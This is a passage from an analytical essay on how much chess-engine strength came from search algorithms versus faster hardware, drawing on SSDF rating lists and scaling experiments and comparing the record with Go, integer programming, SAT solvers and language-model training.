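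The extra time Stockfish 14 needs to match Stockfish 17 also appears to grow in longer games. In matches with 10 seconds per player, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long to play as well as Stockfish 17. For one-minute games, the project estimated 16 times. It extrapolated that figure because Stockfish 14 was still losing with eight times as long, the most it was given in the tests. Stockfish 17 also had a better evaluation function, so search does not account for the whole advantage.

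The advantage did not grow when measured in Elo. With unbalanced openings it was 165 Elo in the fast games and 164 in the slower ones, and with balanced openings it fell from 108 to 72. Draws probably explain much of that fall, but extra time also adds less strength when an engine already has plenty. In older tests in the same collection, giving Stockfish eight times as long added about 390 Elo in 10-second games and 218 in one-minute games. An improvement can therefore be equivalent to a larger and larger speed-up without adding any more Elo.

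### Why the real gains are smaller

The formula counts each ply as the same amount of search whatever the branching factor, but an engine that prunes heavily searches less of each ply. In Hoki's tests, a ten-ply chess search with all three methods solved 70.5% of the problems, compared with 81.3% for a ten-ply search with none of them.

The same tests allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. With futility pruning already on, adding the other two methods cut the number of positions Crafty searched at ten plies from 33.1 million to 0.5 million, a factor of 65. That is equivalent to about six doublings of speed, which would add about 440 Elo at the rate for Stockfish's one-minute games, about 73 Elo per doubling. Hyatt measured a gain of 247 Elo for the two methods in Crafty, a little over half as much.

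The rate comes from a different engine, so the exact proportion means little. But Crafty probably searched deeper than ten plies in Hyatt's games, where the two methods would have saved even more work, so the true shortfall was probably larger.

In Schröder's match, Stockfish 1.8 typically reached 20 to 22 plies in the middlegame with LMR and 15 or 16 without it. If each version searched 10 million positions per move, the one without LMR would have needed about 300 times as long to gain those five or six plies. At 73 Elo per doubling, that much extra time would be worth about 600 Elo. Schröder measured a gain of 108 Elo from LMR, and Hyatt measured 60 in his slower games. The plies LMR added were therefore worth much less than the same number gained from a faster computer.

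The engine uses part of the extra depth to recover what it has skipped, such as the short forced mates that Stockfish can overlook. *Chess AI* explains that many of Stockfish's pruning rules apply only when few plies remain. If a rule wrongly removes a move, the engine considers that move again once iterative deepening has added enough plies, perhaps several rounds later than a full-width search would have.

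## Whether engine ratings jumped, and how much was hardware

Null-move pruning and LMR together made Crafty about 250 Elo stronger. If the world's best program had gained that much when each method arrived, long-running rating lists should show a jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has the longest-running list, which goes back to 1984. Its members play thousands of games between programs at tournament speed, on standard computers that they replace every few years.

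AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study in a wider search for sudden technological progress, found that the best program's SSDF rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. The researchers took the year-end ratings from Wikipedia without checking them, and assumed that ratings rise in a straight line.

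### How large a jump would have to be

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity, in years, as

(new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value.

The past rate is the average rate over the period a researcher judges to be the current trend. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a return to the trend after a long standstill does not count as a jump.

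The best SSDF rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to about 2812 in 2005, or 56 points a year. A ten-year discontinuity would have required eleven years' progress in one year, or about 620 points, enough for the new program to score 97% against the previous year's best. No search method in chess has added close to that much. Even if the best program had gained Crafty's full 247 points from null-move pruning and LMR in a single year, the discontinuity would have been only 3.4 years.

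AI Impacts chose the ten-year threshold to find rare upheavals in many technologies. For chess, the threshold is so high that not crossing it is almost no evidence about whether null-move pruning or LMR brought a step change. Answering that question requires a closer look at the years when the two techniques spread.

### The early 1990s

Ratings from SSDF lists of different dates don't mix well, because the association has repeatedly shifted the whole scale. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it lowered all ratings by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000, the second time because the top programs looked too strong compared with humans. The ratings below therefore all come from a single list, which Sandin and Haworth (2020) published in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*. The programs are the ones that led at the end of each year:

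| Year | Leading program | Machine | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Mephisto Vancouver | 68030, 36 MHz | 2130 | |
| 1992 | ChessMachine Gideon 3 | ARM2, 30 MHz | 2177 | +47 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2 | 486, 50–66 MHz | 2237 | +60 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2308 | +71 in two years |
| 1996 | Rebel 8 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2341 | +33 |
| 1997 | Hiarcs 6 | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 2423 | +82 |

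Donninger's article on null-move pruning appeared in 1993. From 1991 to 1996, the best engine rating rose by 42 points a year, slower than the long-run average.

Even that overstates the progress in software. MChess Pro 5 was rated 2231 on a 486, six points below Genius 2 on the same type of machine, so the whole rise from 1993 to 1995 came from the switch to the Pentium. Likewise, in 1997 Hiarcs 6 and Rebel 8 were level on the older Pentium, and Hiarcs took the lead by 82 points because the testers had a faster one.

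Who wrote the leading programs helps explain why null-move pruning produced no visible jump in ratings. Richard Lang wrote the two Mephisto programs and Ed Schröder wrote Gideon, and they are the two professionals Besogn named as having other ways to prune. Donninger's program, Nimzo 3, reached 2285 on a Pentium 90, and Fritz 3, which won the world championship in 1995, reached 2247. Both were below Genius 3, at 2313. This fits Moreland's view that the null move mostly helped programmers who were not already at the top.

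### 2005 and 2006

LMR spread while the SSDF was using one type of computer, a 1.2 GHz Athlon, so hardware can't confuse the picture:

| Year | Leading program | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14 | 2716 | |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7 | 2764 | +48 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2796 | +32 |
| 2004 | Shredder 8 | 2800 | +4 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | 2812 | +12 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2908 | +96 |
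| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2923 | +15 |

Most of these ratings have a margin of error of 20 to 25 points, so the small changes mean little, but the rise in 2006 stands out. Compared with the long-run trend of 56 points a year, it is a discontinuity of only 0.7 years, but that trend includes gains from faster computers. On the Athlon alone, the best rating had risen by 24 points a year since 2001, so the rise in the year Rybka arrived equalled four years of software progress at that rate.

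The engines known for LMR did not jump ahead. Fruit 2.2.1 is rated 2830 on the same machine, level with Shredder 9 within the margin of error. *Rybka's immortal game*, a Chess.com article, reproduces another list, from the magazine Computer Schach und Spiele, with Rybka 2.2 at 2972, Shredder 10 at 2838, and Toga, an engine based on Fruit, at 2835. So LMR seems to have helped a free engine by a newcomer catch up with the best commercial programs, but Rybka's lead of more than 100 points over all of them must have come mostly from something else.

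### The jump of 2008

Two years later the best SSDF rating rose by about 300 points between one year-end and the next. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that two changes had coincided. Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top, and the SSDF began testing on a Core 2 Quad Q6600, which had twice the clock speed of the Athlon, four cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system.

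Grace separated the effect of hardware from other causes by comparing the SSDF list with CCRL and CEGT, which also rate engines from thousands of games. Those two lists kept their hardware the same in 2008, and their top ratings jumped too. The SSDF's jump was larger by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on its list gained from the new machine.

The SSDF later tested Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, which allows a direct calculation. ChessBase's *Rybka, Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives the early results, and Sandin and Haworth's list gives ratings based on more games:

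| Program and machine | Rating in the early list | Rating in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1, Athlon | 2925 | 2923 |
| Deep Rybka 3, Athlon | 3066 | 3072 |
| Deep Rybka 3, Q6600 | 3227 | 3194 |
| Gain from the new version | 141 | 149 |
| Gain from the new machine | 161 | 122 |

By the later figures, a little over half of the jump came from software. At 56 points a year, the two gains together make a discontinuity of 3.8 years, close to AI Impacts' figure. The new version alone would make a discontinuity of 1.7 years.

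The hardware part of the jump mostly reflects when the SSDF replaced its test machines. It had used the Athlon for about seven years, and it bought the Q6600 after critics complained that its machines were out of date. Players' own computers had been getting faster all along.

Some of the gain came from software, though how much is uncertain. In November 2008 Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, reported that Rybka 3 was about 80 points ahead of the previous version in long games. *CCRL update (26th September 2008)* (2008) put it 200 points ahead of its closest rivals at Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. Rybka 3 marks the clearest jump in the whole record, but neither null-move pruning nor LMR was new by then.

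After 2008 the top ratings barely moved for about four years. Grace, writing in 2013, saw decades of steady progress, one large jump and then nothing, which she found hard to reconcile with the common claim that open source code had brought a burst of improvement. But the flat stretch depends partly on which engines the testers chose, because the SSDF list does not include Houdini, which Grace names as the top-rated program of the time. The stretch also ended soon afterwards. On the same Q6600, the open source engine Stockfish rose from 3202 for version 3, in 2013, to 3411 for version 8, in 2016. That is at least as fast as the long-run trend, without faster hardware.

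### How steps can add up to a smooth line

Suppose three engines each gain 40 points a year from faster computers and routine tuning. A new search method is worth 120 points to engines B and C. Engine A, the leader, already has its own way of pruning, so the method adds only 40 points to it, and its author waits until year 4 to adopt it. B adopts it in year 2 and C in year 3:

| Year | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C | Best rating | Change |
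|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2300 | 2200 | 2150 | 2300 | |
| 1 | 2340 | 2240 | 2190 | 2340 | +40 |
| 2 | 2380 | 2400 | 2230 | 2400 | +60 |
| 3 | 2420 | 2440 | 2390 | 2440 | +40 |
| 4 | 2500 | 2480 | 2430 | 2500 | +60 |
| 5 | 2540 | 2520 | 2470 | 2540 | +40 |

Engines B and C each improve by 160 points in one year, but the best rating never rises by more than 60. By AI Impacts' formula, B's improvement would be a discontinuity of three years, and the largest rise in the best rating would be one of half a year.

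The result depends on who adopts the method first. If A had lacked an alternative and adopted the method in year 2, the best rating would have risen by 160 points that year. Rybka was closer to this case, because Rybka 3 improved on a program that was already well ahead.

The history of null-move pruning and LMR had most of the features that smooth out jumps in ratings. Programmers adopted null-move pruning over nearly two decades. Makers of commercial programs had secretly used a form of reductions since 1981, so any gain it brought to the best ratings came long before LMR had a name. Each method also added less to an engine that already had the other, as in Crafty.

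Close competition has a similar effect. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the top eight Fischer Random engines within 33 points of one another, so the eighth-place engine could improve by 50 points and raise the best rating by only 17.

A rating list can also miss a jump in the leading engine. Stockfish gained about 90 Elo from a neural network added in 2020, after AI Impacts' data end. On the SSDF's AMD machine, Stockfish 11, the last version without the network, was rated 3558 in July 2020, and Stockfish 16 was rated 3582 at the end of 2023 (Sandin 2023, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*). The margins of error are nearly 50 points, and the scale may have shifted slightly between the two lists, but a gain of several hundred points would still be visible. Draws probably hide most of the improvement at that level.

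The SSDF record also covers only computers that an ordinary buyer could own. Its best program in 1997 was rated 2423, while Deep Blue had just beaten a world champion rated above 2800. Ratings of humans and programs are hard to compare, but a record that included special-purpose machines would have been much higher in the 1990s and probably had a different shape.

### How much of the rise was hardware

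Early researchers attributed nearly all rating gains to hardware. Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other in the 1970s and found that each extra ply was worth about 200 Elo, up to a rating of about 2000. David Levy and Monroe Newborn argued in 1991 that the best programs had gained about 200 points for each ply that faster computers added between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that this would mean better software contributed nothing in those eleven years, which is hard to believe. Levy and Newborn also applied Thompson's figure to ratings above 2000, where he had found that extra plies were worth less.

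Grace estimates that programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for roughly half of that, though the evidence was very noisy. A rule of thumb on forums at the time was that each doubling of processor speed added 60 Elo and each doubling of the number of processors added 40. With about 30 more for the 64-bit system, the SSDF's change of machine in 2008 should have added 170 points, but the average program gained 120.

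Sandin and Haworth's list makes a better estimate possible, because the SSDF tested some programs on both the old and the new machine at every change. Averaging their gains gives the value of each new machine:

| Old machine | New machine | Programs tested on both | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 50–66 MHz | Pentium, 90 MHz | 8 | 69 |
| Pentium, 90 MHz | Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 5 | 79 |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | K6-2, 450 MHz | 5 | 69 |
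| K6-2, 450 MHz | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 13 | 90 |
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | Core 2 Quad, 2.4 GHz | 6 | 116 |
| Core 2 Quad, 2.4 GHz | AMD 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 12 | 45 |

The six hardware changes add up to 468 points. The best rating rose by 1,321 points from Genius 2 on a 486 to Stockfish 11 on the AMD machine, so hardware accounts for about 35% of the rise and software for the rest. Hardware's share fell from 44% up to Rybka 3 on the Q6600, which is close to Grace's estimate, to 12% after that. Part of the fall comes from draws and the diminishing value of extra speed, which both reduce the rating points a very strong engine gains from a faster machine.

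Looking only at ordinary PCs also understates how much hardware helped the strongest machines, such as Deep Blue, whose builders could buy more of it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of computing power in chess and four other fields, found that designers had spent heavily to increase computing power faster than the underlying hardware improved.

### A modern engine on old computers

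Another way to separate hardware gains from software gains is to run a modern program at the speed of an old computer. Hippke (2020) did this in *Measuring hardware overhang*, using Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with no neural network. Stockfish played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines, with a limit on how many positions it could search. Hippke then worked out which processors could have searched that many positions in the time available.

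Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on a modern computer. Its rating was about 3000 with the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II PC from 1997, and 2850, about Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. If these ratings are right, the right software could have matched Kasparov on a desktop computer three years before Deep Blue did.

Hippke repeated the experiment a year later with better documentation, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). This time Stockfish 8 played a series of matches against itself, each with half as much computing power as the last. The results show how quickly the value of extra speed declines:

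| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 225 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 101 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 24 |

Hippke now estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 computer, rather than a 1994 one. PCs running the software of their day did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth around ten years of hardware progress.

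The exact year is doubtful. Hippke cites a benchmark in which a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions per second. At the 22.5 seconds per move that the ratings assume, it would search about 140,000 positions per move, enough for a rating of nearly 3000 on Hippke's scale. Self-play probably also exaggerated the loss at each step, which would make the ratings at low speeds too low. But Hippke did not reduce the memory to what old computers had, which would make those ratings too high.

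Comparing an engine with Kasparov adds more uncertainty. The starting rating comes from CCRL, whose testers set their scale by 14 engines on the SSDF list of November 2006, as Graham Banks explained in *Question to the members of the ranking lists* (2010). The SSDF had last adjusted its own scale to human ratings in 2000. An error of 100 points in these calibrations would move Hippke's date by about a year, since the curve is steep there.

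### Christiano's two-way test

These estimates treat software and hardware as separate, but programmers write for the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano divided progress in chess into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. The third part matters for predicting what more research would achieve without more computing power. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure it.

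The experiment takes an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time, and compares them twice:

1. The old engine runs on its original hardware. How little computing power does the new engine need to match it?
2. The new engine runs on modern hardware. How much computing power does the old engine need to match it?

The first comparison shows how much better the new software is at the task the old engine was built for. It may understate what programmers could have achieved, since few still write software for very slow computers. The second comparison also includes the benefit of adapting the software to modern computers.

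The two answers can be far apart, as in the earlier example of a method that lowers the branching factor from 3 to 2. If the old computer searches 1 million positions per move, the new engine can match the old one there with 6,100 positions, or 160 times fewer. On a new computer that searches 100 million, the old engine would need 48,000 times as many positions to keep up. The line between the first and third parts is not sharp, because the code is the same in both comparisons and nobody had to adapt it to either computer.

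Hippke ran parts of the test with two pairs of engines, the first being Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. In fast games, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 while searching about 1/27 as many positions. These ratios are close, so this pair shows no sign of adaptation to bigger computers. But the second figure rests on only ten games, and Hippke did not slow the engines to the speed of a much older machine.

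Stockfish's measurements in the previous section show the pattern Christiano had in mind. The extra time that Stockfish 14 needed to match Stockfish 17 appeared to grow in longer games.

The first pair also shows how much the choice of rating matters. Stockfish gained 631 Elo between versions 3 and 13 in the developers' self-play tests, but only 379 on the CCRL list, where it faced many other engines. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster, which was worth 189 Elo to Stockfish 3. Hardware therefore added either 30% or 50% as much Elo as the new software, depending on the rating used. Counting in doublings of processor speed avoids this choice, and by that measure hardware provided three doublings while the new software was worth five.

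Hippke's second pair had a much wider gap. Rebel 6, one of Schröder's programs from the mid-1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a modern server, with Stockfish searching 17.5 million positions per move. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which corresponds to a difference of about 940 Elo. Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 at that speed, which puts Rebel at about 2690 on modern hardware. Hippke compared this with Rebel's rating of 2415 on a Pentium 90 and concluded that computers roughly 200 times faster had added 274 points, or 23% of the total gain.

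However, the 2415 rating comes from a 1996 SSDF list, before the association lowered its scale by 100 points. On the 2020 list, Rebel 6 is rated 2308 on the same machine. With 2308 as the starting point, hardware added about 380 points, or 29% of the total. That is not far from the 35% that the SSDF's changes of machine imply.

Hippke also found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while searching 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million, or 800 times fewer. But Rebel ran at the speed of a modern computer in that test, so the result does not settle Christiano's first question. The second depends on how much computing power Rebel would need to match Stockfish at full speed, which Hippke did not measure. The size of the adaptation effect is still unknown for engines 25 years apart.

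### Objections to the test

Several people who replied to Christiano thought the number of positions searched was too simple a measure of computing power. One noted that modern engines rely on a very large transposition table, while old ones had little memory. Christiano wanted to match the old computer's memory for this reason, although Hippke believed it made a difference of only a few Elo points. Multiple processors cause a similar problem, because most engines before about 1996 could not use them efficiently and Stockfish benefits from them more than its rivals do.

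One person warned that matches between Stockfish versions exaggerate its progress, and that Hippke's rule of thumb of 70 Elo per doubling of speed was too high. Christiano's design partly avoids these problems because it involves finding the amount of computing power at which two engines play equally well, which doesn't require ratings.

Neural networks make it harder to separate hardware gains from software gains. A participant who knew Go programs better than chess engines argued that the strongest ones owe their strength to networks that nobody could have trained on the computers of 20 years ago. KataGo, a Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it hardly searches, and old programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. If the argument is right, the progress would come from new hardware, even though the finished program runs on a slow machine.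 Christiano proposed using a version of Stockfish from before it had a neural network, and leaving out opening books and endgame tables if making them took more computing power than the old engine's developers had available.

The broadest objection came from a participant who argued that chess is a poor guide to AI in general. Chess has a long, clean record, they said, because progress was slow and came from many small, specialised tricks, whereas in other fields a single paper has cut the computing power needed by many orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems people already cared about, and that machine learning also advances through many small tricks. He said he would gladly pay for similar studies of factoring and other problems, since results from several fields would be better evidence than chess alone.

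## Predicting algorithmic progress in search-based systems

By 1985, some of the ideas that later made chess programs much stronger were in print, and ratings had risen steadily enough to extrapolate. A forecaster could have used both kinds of evidence to predict how strong the programs would become, but chess alone cannot show how far to trust either. Other tree-search programs provide a test, including those for Go, integer programming (finding the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints) and satisfiability, or SAT (deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true).

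### How long ideas waited

The dates below for linear and integer programming come from Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), and those for satisfiability come mostly from a timeline by Sharad Malik. The dates for "wide use" are a matter of judgement and could be off by a few years.

| Method | First description | Convincing demonstration | Wide use |
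|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible-move selection | 1950 | 1967 | Until the mid-1970s, then abandoned |
| Full-width search in chess | 1950 | Mid-1970s | About 1980 |
| Null-move pruning | 1975 | 1990–1993 | Mid-1990s |
| Futility pruning | 1986 or earlier | 1986–1992 | Late 1990s |
| Late move reductions | 1981 in products, 1989 in print | 2005 | About 2006 |
| ProbCut in Othello | 1995 | 1995 | Late 1990s |
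| NNUE | 2018, for shogi | 2020 | From 2020 |
| Monte Carlo search in Go | 1993 | 2006 | About 2008 |
| Clause learning in SAT | 1996 | 1996–2001 | Early 2000s |
| Dual simplex method as a general solver | 1954 | About 1990 | Mid-1990s |
| Cutting planes in general solvers | 1954 | 1983–1987 | 1998 |

Six of the ten successful methods took 15 years or more to go from publication to wide use. Full-width search needed faster computers, commercial secrecy held back late move reductions, and the first published null move lacked the reduced depth that later made it valuable. So an early date in the table does not mean that a reader at the time could have seen how useful the idea would be. ProbCut, clause learning and NNUE spread much faster, probably because each soon led to a program that clearly beat the existing ones.

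The table also has hindsight bias because it leaves out nearly all the ideas that failed. Someone searching the chess literature in the early 1990s for the next large gain would have found null-move pruning, marginal forward pruning, the GAMMA algorithm and B\*, but only null-move pruning became a standard part of strong engines. Even good experimental results were an unreliable guide. Verified null-move pruning won its 2002 match convincingly but then did not improve Crafty. A fair test, which nobody seems to have done, would list every search method published in, say, 1985 to 1995 and count how many the leading programs used ten years later.

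Experts did not do well at predicting which methods would succeed either. Marsland advised programmers to avoid forward pruning just before it became dominant, although his suggestion that a statistically sound version might work anticipated ProbCut. Bixby recalls a general feeling in the mid-1980s that the simplex algorithm for linear programming, then almost 40 years old, could not be improved much. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one leading solver about 3,300 times faster, not counting hardware gains. These forecasts were too pessimistic, but people remember them because surprising progress followed, and are less likely to record pessimistic forecasts that came true.

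### Extrapolating the trend or expecting jumps

One approach extends the trend in the best program's performance and ignores individual methods. It assumes that total progress is steadier than its parts because gains overlap, rivals adopt them at different times and many small improvements fill the gaps. It also assumes that hardware and research effort will keep growing roughly as before. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace found that improvement tended to be relatively smooth on the scale of years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats that conclusion and estimates, with low confidence, that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. The data behind both stop in 2013.

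From 1991 to 2005 the best SSDF rating rose by 49 points a year. Extending that trend from 2005 gives a forecast that is 14 points too low for 2007, 236 too low for 2008, 63 too low for Stockfish 8 in 2016 and about 40 too low for Stockfish 11 in mid-2020. Except in 2008, the year of Rybka 3, these errors are small for a straight-line forecast. By the end of 2023 the forecast was 107 points too high because draws had compressed the scale, even though Stockfish had just made its largest gain ever. A trend in Elo can therefore stop while the software is still improving quickly.

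The other approach is to expect rare jumps in progress at times nobody can predict. It assumes that a few ideas produce far larger gains than the rest and that one team may find such an idea first. Rybka 3 and NNUE are the obvious examples from chess. But a forecast of a jump at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong. To be useful, the forecast has to include a size and a rate, such as a 10% chance each year of a gain equal to at least three normal years of progress.

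The trend is the better guide to the best program's strength a decade ahead. It is little help in predicting how far one program might pull ahead of its rivals next year, and the possibility of jumps matters more for forecasts that short. Forecasters using either approach would not have predicted that a jump would come in 2008.

### Go

Alpha-beta programs played Go poorly, mainly because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers developed in 2006, estimates a position's value by playing many quick games from it, called playouts. In a common version, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

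w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total number of playouts from the position, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 100 playouts. Move A has won 50 out of 80 and scores 0.625 + 0.240 = 0.865. Move B has won only 10 out of 20 but scores 0.5 + 0.480 = 0.980, so B gets the next playout. Like late move reductions, the method gives doubtful moves less attention without ruling them out.

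Grace measured Go progress in stones, the free moves a stronger player gives a weaker one to make the game even. In challenge matches against strong young players up to 2000, programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year, though unevenly: the handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not move in another three. From 2009 to 2013, with Monte Carlo search in wide use, the program Zen gained close to one rank a year on a Go server, and a rank is about one stone. The new method kept progress going, but there is no obvious jump in the yearly rate. (The two records use different opponents and leave a gap in the middle, so they could hide a short one.)

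In March 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional, Yoshio Ishida, after receiving a four-stone handicap. If programs improved by one stone a year from then, they would catch up with professionals in about 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions within a Monte Carlo tree search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The predicted date was only about a year too late, although one handicap game against a player past his prime is an unreliable starting point.

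Compared with other programs, however, AlphaGo was a large jump. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it a four-stone handicap, which put it more than four years ahead at the usual rate of progress. Extrapolation came close to predicting when programs would overtake people, but it would not have predicted the size of AlphaGo's lead over other programs.

### Integer programming

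An integer programming solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier linear problem. If the solution contains fractions, the solver splits the problem in two, for instance by requiring x ≤ 3 in one branch and x ≥ 4 in the other. It discards a branch when even its fractional solution is worse than the best whole-number solution found so far.

Cutting planes reduce the number of branches. Suppose a solver has to maximise x + y, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers and 2x + 2y ≤ 3. With fractions allowed, the maximum is 1.5. But x + y must be a whole number, so the solver can add the constraint x + y ≤ 1, which removes the fractional solutions above 1 and no valid ones. The maximum is then 1, and the solver doesn't need to branch. Unlike null-move pruning, cutting planes can't lead to a wrong answer.

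George Dantzig and two colleagues used cutting planes on a travelling salesman problem in 1954. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified two commercial solvers to show that cutting planes and presolve (simplifying a problem before the search) could solve real problems that had looked intractable. The commercial versions kept their old methods. Bixby (2002) wrote that these techniques often turned unsolvable models into straightforward ones.

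In 1998, the developers of the solver CPLEX went through some 30 years of unused theory and implemented as much of it as they could. Bixby later ran 12 versions of CPLEX on identical computers with 1,892 real problems. The 1998 version was more than ten times as fast as the one before it. From 1991 to 2007 the combined speedup was about 29,000-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, so the 1998 step equaled about three and a half years of average progress. The second-largest step was a factor of nearly 5.5, and the other nine averaged a doubling each. Measured in doublings, the two largest steps supplied about 40% of the total, so small improvements accounted for most of the speedup here too.

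This is the best case for predicting a jump from published work, because the methods and the evidence that they worked had been available for over a decade. Yet Bixby believes that leading researchers would have said beforehand that a standard solver could not handle so many real problems. He helped create CPLEX and is recalling other people's views years later, so his account of the surprise is weaker evidence than his measurements.

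Linear programming is the worst case for extrapolation. The 3,300-fold gain from 1988 to 2004 works out to a factor of 1.66 a year. At that rate, there would have been another 57-fold gain by 2012, but Bixby reports essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms over those eight years.

### Satisfiability

Early SAT solvers assigned values to variables one at a time and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Clause learning records the reason for each contradiction. If a solver has set p, q, r and s to true and finds that p and s alone cause the contradiction, it adds a rule that p and s cannot both be true. It then avoids that combination in the rest of the search, whatever the values of q and r. The solver GRASP introduced the method in 1996, and from 2001 Chaff and its successors combined it with much faster code.

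The measured gain depends heavily on who chose the problems. In a set collected by one of GRASP's developers, a 1994 solver needed 311 seconds for one problem and GRASP needed 0.02, a factor of about 15,000. Every solver up to 2008 failed on two other problems in the set. For problems that recurred in competitions between 2007 and 2011, Grace found that the best time fell by 19% a year on average, and by more on the harder problems. The competition figures come from after the main breakthrough, which may explain some of the difference, but Grace also warns that examples chosen in hindsight tend to exaggerate progress.

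Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran something close to Christiano's two-way test. They gave old and new solvers 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019:

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
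| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On the old computer, the best old solver solved 73 problems and the best new solver solved 106. On the new computer, the best old solver solved 93. New software alone therefore added 33 problems and new hardware alone added 20, so software mattered at least as much as hardware, but together they added 122.

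In both the old and the new group, the solver that did worst on the 1999 computer did best on the 2019 one. A forecaster who tested the solvers on the 1999 computer would have chosen the wrong ones. But the problems come from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had widely used them to tune solvers, which favours the newer programs.

### The argument over applying chess to AI

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published an essay against forecasting advanced AI from the computing power of the brain, arguing that the computing power required depends on algorithms nobody has yet found. In the discussion that followed, Christiano cited an unpublished comparison by Hippke of Fritz, the 1995 world champion program, and Stockfish 8. A team could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power if it had Stockfish's algorithms, or for far less than a thousandth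 of the cost if it had modern hardware and the old algorithms.

By that measure hardware had contributed more. Christiano added that software had contributed more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old algorithms could hardly reach that level on any computer. He thought the fiftyfold figure was the relevant one for judging a sudden lead in AI, because it shows how much a team with 20 extra years of software knowledge could have saved. He noted that a comparison with Deep Blue would give a much larger figure.

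Another participant suggested a rough formula for a program's rating, log(log C) + t, where C is computing power and t is time. If C grows exponentially, log C is proportional to t, and with suitable units the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The hardware term, 1/t, keeps shrinking while the software term stays constant. This toy model loosely fits the SSDF record, where hardware's share of the gains also shrank.

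The participants who doubted the comparison did not dispute the chess results. One thought that better software might change the computing power needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware does. The chess record shows no change close to that size, but chess may be a poor test of the claim. The critic who had told Christiano that chess was atypical considered its long, clean record a sign of selection bias.

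Christiano answered that chess data are clean mainly because the task has stayed the same, whereas image recognition researchers keep moving to harder tasks. He also expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, SAT or factoring more than a problem like multiplication, where software had long ago stopped improving much. His reply is reasonable, but it does not remove the bias. Integer programming and SAT also have long histories, and both had larger jumps than Christiano's critic would expect of such fields.

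### A few large innovations in language models

Language models provide a newer test of whether progress comes from many small improvements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations responsible.

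In initial removal tests on small models, most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. Hyatt found the same kind of overlap between null-move pruning and late move reductions.

They then trained models of different sizes and compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of quality to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data.

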